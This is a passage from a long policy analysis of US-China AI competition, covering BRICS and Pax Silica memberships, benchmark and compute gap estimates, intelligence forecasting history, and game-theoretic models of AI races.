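By that list, six of the ten confirmed BRICS members signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. India, the UAE, Egypt and Iran did not. Five of the ten BRICS partner countries also signed (Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Uzbekistan). The other 18 founders, including Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia, are neither members nor partners. So this is not a BRICS body, and it is open to countries outside BRICS. On 12 September, Xi invited the BRICS members to join it, though six of them had already signed.

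States that did not sign were not necessarily siding with the United States. Iran, a US adversary, did not sign either.

Pax Silica is closer to an exclusive club. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 to reduce what it called "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply pressure. The department said at the time that it did not intend to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Jewish Insider describes the aim more bluntly as reducing global dependence on China.

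The UAE sent a delegation to the launch, but neither it nor the Netherlands signed that day, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The UAE signed in January, India in February and the Netherlands in June. Also in June, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed the coalition, put the number of signatories at 22. ITIF counts 25 by August. The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists 24 countries in October, plus Taiwan, which participates but has not signed. The two later figures agree if the 25th signatory is the European Commission, which is not a country.

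The coalition has also begun to set up joint projects. Helberg announced PaxPass, an application backed by $50 million in American money, to speed up shipments of goods that the AI industry needs. He also announced a joint economic zone in Kazakhstan to secure minerals. The sums are small for the AI industry, but the projects are more concrete than Xi's cloud platform, which does not yet have a budget or a location.

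In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, ten of the participants set out what they want to protect. The text, as Tulsa Today reprints it, covers two categories:

- *Sensitive technologies*: goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains, where theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage.
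- *Critical infrastructure*: the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend.

The State Department proposed five follow-up working groups on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, security hubs and safe harbours, and the security of AI.

This language is exclusionary, but it leaves the signatories a lot of room in how they apply it. They named no hostile actor. They reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government still has its own, and the text contains no penalty for lax enforcement. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected anyway, saying that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings.

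Her objection partly explains why BRICS does so poorly on exclusion, which its members say they oppose. In New Delhi they called for "globally interoperable" rules on supply chain security, and anybody can download the models central to Xi's offer. A group that campaigns for wider access to technology would look inconsistent if it began withholding its own.

### Canada, New Zealand and the table of memberships

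The Five Eyes countries have not moved together either. The United States, the UK and Australia signed Pax Silica's founding declaration at the launch and the San Francisco Declaration in November. Canada attended the launch only as a guest, alongside Taiwan, the EU and the OECD, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. New Zealand does not appear in the accounts of the launch or the June expansion. In November, Helberg said he expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign next, and did not name Canada or New Zealand, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

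Canada has meanwhile turned to Europe. It became the 39th state to take part in EuroHPC on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Ten days later it signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security with eight other governments, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better reporting of serious incidents (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither the United States nor any BRICS member signed.

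The table covers signatures up to mid-November 2026. A dash means no reported signature.

| State | Group | World AI Cooperation Organisation | Pax Silica founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| China | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| Egypt | BRICS | – | – | – | – |
| Ethiopia | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| India | BRICS | – | February 2026 | Yes | – |
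| Indonesia | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| Iran | BRICS | – | – | – | – |
| Russia | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| South Africa | BRICS | Yes | – | – | – |
| UAE | BRICS | – | January 2026 | Yes | – |
| Australia | Five Eyes | – | December 2025 | Yes | – |
| Canada | Five Eyes | – | – (guest at launch) | – | Yes |
| New Zealand | Five Eyes | – | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | Five Eyes | – | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
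| United States | Five Eyes | – | December 2025 | Yes | – |

Six of the ten BRICS members are in China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, two are in the American coalition, Pax Silica, and Egypt and Iran are in neither. No full member is in both, perhaps because governments feel they must choose, but Kazakhstan, a BRICS partner, joined both. The State Department counted it among the nine parties joining Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later it helped found the Chinese organisation in Shanghai.

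### India, the UAE, Brazil and Russia

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration nine weeks after hosting the group's summit in New Delhi. At the summit, the Indian government supported a "self-reliant" digital ecosystem. In the San Francisco Declaration, it agreed that countries become resilient by "reducing excessive dependencies". Both texts are consistent with not wanting to depend on anyone, so India could have signed both sincerely.

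India's stated policy fits this reading. At the AI Impact Summit it pressed for developing countries to have wider access to compute, data and models. At home it is building its own capacity through the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that subsidises compute and supports Indian models. India joined Pax Silica on the day the summit closed, after China had endorsed the summit's declaration. The Indian Express adds that India and China both want to be the leading voice of the Global South, a motive officials are less likely to include in a communiqué. Joining a Chinese-founded organisation in Shanghai, with Pakistan among the founders, would not help India's claim to that role.

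The UAE has moved closer to Washington than India has. The two governments have an AI Acceleration Partnership, and Helberg said in June that the United States would reaffirm how much it valued the relationship, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He also praised Emirati courage in an "incredibly trying time", presumably referring to the Middle East tensions that had set the UAE against Iran within BRICS. At the same summit, officials from the United States, Israel and the UAE held their first three-way economic dialogue.

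This is the American account, and Helberg has a coalition to promote, but an Emirati explanation is consistent with it. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, told the Financial Times that his company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the remark was more than commercial. The UAE has largely chosen the American side on chips. It still attends BRICS summits and endorses the declarations, which has not harmed its standing in Washington so far.

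Brazil looks like the opposite case, since it signed in Shanghai and is not reported to have signed Pax Silica, but its reasons are mostly not about China. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that control over AI was becoming concentrated in a few people and companies, and in even fewer countries. He asked for an intergovernmental system of AI governance in which every state has a seat. The Shanghai organisation at least resembles that, since any state can help to found it and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. But Lula's complaint about concentration applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones, and a Brazilian government that took it seriously would be wary of a cloud platform run from China.

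Russia has more to gain from a real BRICS bloc than any other member, because Western sanctions cut it off from advanced chips and it has no American offer to consider. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that it would be unacceptable and dangerous for foreign AI systems to dominate in Russia, and complained that Western ones tended to ignore Russian culture. A year later he announced an AI Alliance Network to bring together AI associations and development institutions from BRICS and other interested countries, but the network does not give Russia access to other governments' compute.

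Even Russia's interest in a bloc has limits. If the danger is foreign dominance, a Russian AI industry that runs on Chinese models has replaced one dependence with another. Putin may well prefer to depend on China, but Russia would then be China's customer rather than its equal in a bloc.

These four governments all say they want more control over their own technology, but they differ on whose help they will accept to get it. BRICS gives them no way to resolve this difference.

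### Why BRICS could still matter

BRICS can still be useful to its members as a forum without acting as a bloc, and there are decent reasons to think it will have some influence on AI.

BRICS officials keep meeting on mundane subjects where agreement is possible. The New Delhi Declaration has passages on AI in electricity grids, small manufacturers and banking, and the leaders welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy. If regulators in ten large countries regularly compare notes, they may come to write similar rules without negotiating a treaty, which would matter to any company that sells AI in those markets. This kind of influence is slow and hard to measure.

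BRICS members have also pooled money before. In 2014 the five members at the time agreed to found the New Development Bank with equal shares, and it has been lending since 2016. India and China took part despite their rivalry, which shows that consensus can produce an institution with its own capital when all the members expect to benefit.

The most concrete reason is that China takes the chair in 2027, and with it control of the agenda. Xi can therefore propose the open-source community and the cloud platform again, as The Indian Express expects he could, this time with a year of preparatory meetings under Chinese direction. He laid some groundwork in Shanghai in July 2026, when he proposed centres for AI applications with BRICS, the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries. Spread over five years,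 that is 1,000 places a year for most of the world's population, so the programme will have to grow considerably before it shapes any country's AI industry.

India can still object, and under the consensus rule one firm objection is enough to keep a project out of the declaration. But China could start the community without the declaration, with whichever members want to join. The six that have joined the World AI Cooperation Organisation are obvious candidates. The leaders have already agreed that participation in the cable project is voluntary, and India might let others go ahead rather than block them.

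Such a project would bring some BRICS members closer to China without making BRICS a bloc. How much closer would depend on details that were still missing in September, above all who hosts the cloud platform and who can switch it off.

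## How far apart the two sides are and how anyone knows

The best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to eight months in 2026, depending on who measured the gap and which tests they used. People usually mean this gap when they say the United States is ahead. The United States also has far more compute and better chips. But China has the best open-weight model, generates about twice as much electricity and obtains most of the world's AI patents, so which country is ahead depends on the measure.

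### The best models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that covers models of different ages. He then found the first publicly available closed model to reach that score and counted the days since.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

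Raschka compared open models with closed ones. His figure is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States only because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. A closed Chinese model could be better than Kimi.

A three-month lag does not mean that Moonshot will catch up in three months. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. If progress speeds up, the same lag represents a bigger difference in ability.

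The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI puts models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were not all given the same tests. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher.

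In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to the American models of the time, but CAISI thought it was closer to OpenAI's older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, as similar in general ability to an American model six months older and in hacking skill to one four months older.

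CAISI's next subject was Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, which it tested with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task:

- *Attacking a simulated company network.* The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six and seven for the two strongest models tested earlier.
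- *Exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser.* The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never managed it, while the most capable models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal who can use only the publicly available versions, the gap may therefore be smaller than in these scores.

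Two other groups have measured the gap in cyber capabilities over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, with those of earlier closed models, and also gives estimates for other skills.

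| Tester | Model tested | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
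| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, while Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 95%. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Someone could use the first result to argue that China has caught up, or the second to argue that it is far behind.

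PortBench is private and the tournament problems are public, which probably matters because public questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune their models to do well on them. The mathematics problems have also become too easy to separate good models from each other. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

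Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 points on its main index, the Intelligence Index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, giving 60% of the weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers, and more weight to practical tasks. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

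Even that depended on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. Among models that anyone could already download, the distance was 26 points. (Points on the old and new versions are not the same unit, so "four times as far behind" would be wrong.)

Fedasiuk's claim was reasonable for the July index but wrong for hacking, where the British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind that month.

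Units cause confusion as well. According to a commonly cited figure from Stanford's AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. The 2.7% means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but the 39-point difference implies that people should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

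CAISI's April report showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The Decoder suspects a political motive at CAISI, and an agency does have reasons to shade its results when its government wants to win a race. But CAISI published its scores and methods for GLM-5.2, and it found a smaller lag for that model than it had for DeepSeek. The use of private tests explains the disagreement at least as well as a political motive does.

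### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders could use. Companies normally have newer models they haven't released, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score privately before outsiders could measure it.

In late 2026 OpenAI took the rare step of publishing a chart of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it before the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. The chart shows a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the company's next, unreleased model, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If Chinese companies published the same figure, outsiders could compare laboratories directly, though not precisely, because companies split text into different units and use different test data. Perplexity also leaves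 out everything a model learns in later training.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether counting secret models would make the gap bigger or smaller. American companies have more compute to train such models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, has argued that Chinese developers may well have excellent private models too, and that assuming otherwise would be arrogant. He offers no evidence of a particular model, but his point is fair, because publishing weights is a business decision and a company or government could keep its best model private.

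### Compute and chips

The gap is much larger in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They are writing for Epoch AI, which worked it out mostly from satellite pictures:

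1. *Find the buildings in use.* The analysts looked for finished structures, blurred colours that give away spinning cooling fans, water vapour above the towers, and cars parked outside. By August 2026 three buildings dense enough for AI were running, and a fourth was nearly ready.
2. *Turn cooling into power.* The number and size of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much electricity the computers inside can draw. For all four buildings the answer was 286 megawatts. The campus substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230) give a rough check.
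3. *Allow for empty racks.* Reports put occupancy in the area at about 76%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for the three buildings in use.
4. *Turn power into chips.* From Huawei's chip sales, and the delay between sale and installation, Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* sets out this step.
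5. *Convert to a common unit.* An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of one, so the campus comes to some 81,000.

Colossus 2, at 14 times that, would have over 1.1 million. The occupancy rate and the mix of chips are educated guesses, so the true share might be 5% or 10%, but no plausible correction would make the two sites equal. If anything, the unit overstates Huawei's capacity, because it counts theoretical speed and ignores how well thousands of chips work together, where Nvidia has more mature software.

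China has a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, still about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported that a third site in the region, the Envision Galaxy Campus, could support a million AI chips and deliver a million petaflops (*World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Those figures are the campus's design capacity. In May all of Inner Mongolia had 277,000 petaflops of AI compute, about 17% of the Chinese total, according to Trivium China (2026). The new campus alone would have more than three times as much if it were full of chips, but China does not have the chips to fill it.

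Chip output explains why. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by their performance, and found that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, partly because of American export controls. (Calling Nvidia's output American is a simplification. It designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.)

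Counting Chinese buildings and Chinese chips still understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they also rent foreign machines over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, the rented capacity is about twelve times Horinger's, and satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show it.

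The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to explain how the best Chinese models can be only months behind with so much less compute. In Heffernan's summary, it estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By its estimate, Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. This leaves a gap of about six and a half months, close to what the tests show. The calculation assumes that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, so if that rate is wrong, the estimate for distillation is wrong too.

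In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects China's AI lag to grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

### Talent, electricity and use

On several other measures China is level or ahead. It leads in AI publications, patents and industrial robots, and a Chinese machine, LineShine, topped the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026). The list is a poor guide to AI because it ranks machines by how fast they do a type of high-precision arithmetic common in scientific computing, and because the owners of big AI data centres mostly don't enter them.

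Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that most measures of the gap between the United States and China are misleading. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra electricity cannot make up for missing chips. She also cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. People of Chinese origin made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so counting talent by birthplace and by workplace gives opposite answers.

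Her argument is strongest for a contest over who has the best model, but being at the frontier matters less for winning customers. By late 2026 Chinese models often took the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, mainly because they are cheap and open.

There is no comparable public measure of military AI. Armed forces do not submit their targeting systems to independent testers, and a badly organised air force may gain little from having a good chatbot. The cyber tests come closest, because armed forces and spies do hack, but the tests only show what a model can do against undefended targets.

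### The other members on the same measures

Without China, BRICS would hardly appear in any of these comparisons. In July 2026, six companies had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta are American, and Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. None of the six is from Russia, India, Brazil or the UAE.

Those four countries do build models:

- *Russia*: the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex have their own chatbots, strongest in Russian, but sanctions limit the chips they can buy.
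- *India*: start-ups such as Sarvam AI concentrate on Indian languages. The country trains many AI researchers, and many of the best work in the United States.
- *Brazil*: the company Maritaca AI specialises in Portuguese and built its first models by further training Meta's.
- *The UAE*: its Falcon model briefly led a popular ranking of open models in 2023. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 released K2 Think, which they built on a Chinese model and ran on American chips.

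The UAE probably has the best prospects of the four in compute because of a huge data-centre campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is a partner there and Nvidia supplies the chips under American export licences, so it would be odd to count this capacity as a BRICS asset.

The Five Eyes are just as lopsided. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, China had about 15%, and all other countries, including the other four Five Eyes members and the other nine BRICS members, had the remaining 10%. Their sample covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total.

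Britain has more to offer in talent. Google DeepMind is based in London, though an American company owns it. Britain is also unusually good at measurement. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that AISI is widely considered the most capable government body of its kind. Canada trained many of the field's pioneers and has a respectable developer, Cohere, but no frontier laboratory. Australia and New Zealand have neither a comparable developer nor a frontier laboratory.

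In capability and compute, then, "US-aligned states against BRICS" is very nearly the United States against China.

### How intelligence agencies estimate a rival's AI

Intelligence agencies do some of the same work as Epoch AI and CAISI. They photograph data centres, trace chip shipments and test models that anyone can download. Their only real advantage over outsiders is that they can also try to learn about unreleased models and secret programmes by intercepting messages, breaking into networks or recruiting people in the laboratories.

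Officials may know less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless chip sellers and cloud companies must identify their customers, leaving only the hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. The former State Department official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1, the model that startled Western markets in January 2025, within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government.

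The "missile gap" of the late 1950s began with a bad estimate. After the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American agencies knew it had a rocket that could reach the United States, but not how many it was building. Their spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet industry *could* produce. In 1958 they projected as many as 500 in the early 1960s.

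The estimate stayed high for several reasons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When analysts found no launch sites, some concluded that the Soviets had hidden them. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for the highest figures, while the Army and the Navy thought there were very few. In June 1961 the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. That September they used new satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

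Similar errors are easy to make with AI. Qian lists three in the American debate: mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. An analyst could easily make the first error with the Envision campus, but a planned million-chip building is about as weak a guide to actual capability as Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages. Inner Mongolia plans to spend 731 billion yuan on computing infrastructure, but projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of that sum.

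In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement about China's goal is well founded, since Beijing has published much the same goal, but it is not evidence of how close China is to achieving it.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Agencies may have made a similar, smaller mistake about Chinese AI. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that models from China and Japan had come closer to the frontier, and sooner, than intelligence agencies had expected.

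The report is worth taking seriously, but its evidence is thin. It relies on unnamed officials and does not give the earlier forecast, so nobody can tell whether the agencies were wrong by two months or two years. Its Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, switches between publicly available models, including American ones, so it does not show that Japan can build a frontier model. Its main Chinese example was GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis had placed alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About two weeks later, CAISI published its own results, in which GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench and on exploiting browser flaws.

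Chinese developers may well have surprised the agencies and still been about half a year behind. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because launch sites are large, fixed and easy to recognise. They can do the same for data centres, within limits. But an unreleased model is a file, so photographs of the building that holds it can't show how good it is.

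## Why states race, hold back or hedge

Washington and Beijing can test each other's released models but not the private ones, so each has to base its plans on guesses. This can lead to what political scientists call the *security dilemma*. A state that feels unsafe arms itself, and its rival arms too because it can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted an advantage.

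The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. AI for hacking meets the second condition, because a model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software can find the same flaws for a thief. It is less clear that attackers have the advantage, because a software company can run the model on its own code before releasing it.

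Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, illustrated the dilemma in November 2026 when he said that Chinese models were behind AI attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). An official in Beijing could make the same argument about American models and Chinese laboratories. Chen Yixin, the Chinese security minister, came close to doing so when he cited American models as the sign that hacking had become automated.

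### A worked example

A small game shows when this kind of fear leads to a race. Two states each choose whether to race for better AI or hold back. The numbers are invented, and measure how much a state values each outcome:

- If both hold back, each gets 5.
- If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −3.
- If both race, each has an even chance of 10 or −3, which averages 3.5.
- Racing can cause an accident, which costs each side C no matter who caused it. The chance is 10% if one state races and 20% if both do.

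This is what a state can expect on average:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −3 − 0.1C |
| Race | 10 − 0.1C | 3.5 − 0.2C |

Suppose the rival holds back. Racing is then better if 10 − 0.1C is more than 5, so if C is below 50. If the rival races, racing is better as long as 3.5 − 0.2C is more than −3 − 0.1C, so if C is below 65. The best choice therefore depends on the cost of an accident:

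- *C below 50: racing is always better.* This is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 40, both states race and get −4.5 each, although they could have had 5 each by holding back.
- *C between 50 and 65: the best choice matches the rival's.* At C = 60, a lone racer gets 4, which is less than the 5 from mutual restraint. But a state whose rival races gets −9 if it holds back and −8.5 if it races too.
- *C above 65: restraint is always better.* At C = 80, a state whose rival races gets −11 by holding back and −12.5 by joining in.

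When C is between 50 and 65, the outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (6.5 − 0.1C)/1.5. This threshold is 87% at C = 52 and 33% at C = 60. Convincing both governments that accidents are somewhat worse than they had thought can therefore do as much good as a lot of confidence-building.

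The two governments may also disagree about C. If one puts it at 80 and the other at 40, the first holds back and the second races.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the case for racing, which it describes as resting on a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the example, it argues that C is larger and the prize of 10 is smaller than advocates of racing assume. It also argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, which the table can't represent because both states choose once and at the same time.

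The example leaves out a lot else:

- *Repetition.* Real governments choose again every few months, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating, provided they can see which is which.
- *Degrees of caution.* A state can speed up a little, or race in chips and hold back in autonomous weapons.
- *Companies.* Most of the racing is between private laboratories, several of them in the same country.
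- *Everyone else.* Brazil and New Zealand would suffer from a global accident without having had a choice to make.
- *Head starts.* The United States is ahead, so the odds in a race between two racers aren't even.

A bigger lead makes the laggard more willing to stop racing and the leader less willing. If the leader wins 80% of the time when both race, its average payoff before accidents is 7.4 and the laggard's is −0.4. When the other side races, the laggard now does better by giving up once C passes 26, while the leader does better by racing until C reaches 104.

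In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in an experiment are a poor stand-in for a state's leaders, but the finding is a reason to be careful about assuming that a state far behind will resign itself to losing.

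### "Racing to the precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a well-known formal model of an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be:

1. Several teams (n of them) compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. If μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners.
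4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. It depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

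| What each team knows | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the high-enmity case, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know nothing and 42% when they know everything. A team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners would improve its odds too little to justify the risk. With full knowledge, the leader sees exactly how close its rival is and has to cut precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. This happens at s = Δ/e, where s is the share of possible precautions the leader takes, Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.1 takes a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster,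 while a leader with a lead of 1 can take every precaution and be completely safe.

Knowing more about rivals can raise the danger, but it doesn't always. When enmity is lower, two teams that know about each other are safer than two that each know only about themselves. Extra competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the high-enmity case has a 60% risk even if no team knows anything about itself or its rivals.

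The model's most extreme assumption is that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), where a lead only improves a team's chances. They call a race more *decisive* the more a small lead matters. In their model, when information about capabilities is shared, teams that discover they are far apart can take fewer risks, but teams that discover they are close take more. The first effect is usually larger, so public knowledge tends to be safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive.

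Other models change the timing or the prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback, a risk that grows the more often they break the rules. Developers who ignore safety tend to win if the finish is close. If it is far off, society gains from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules aren't always an improvement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise makes winning less valuable, so firms have less to gain from cutting corners.

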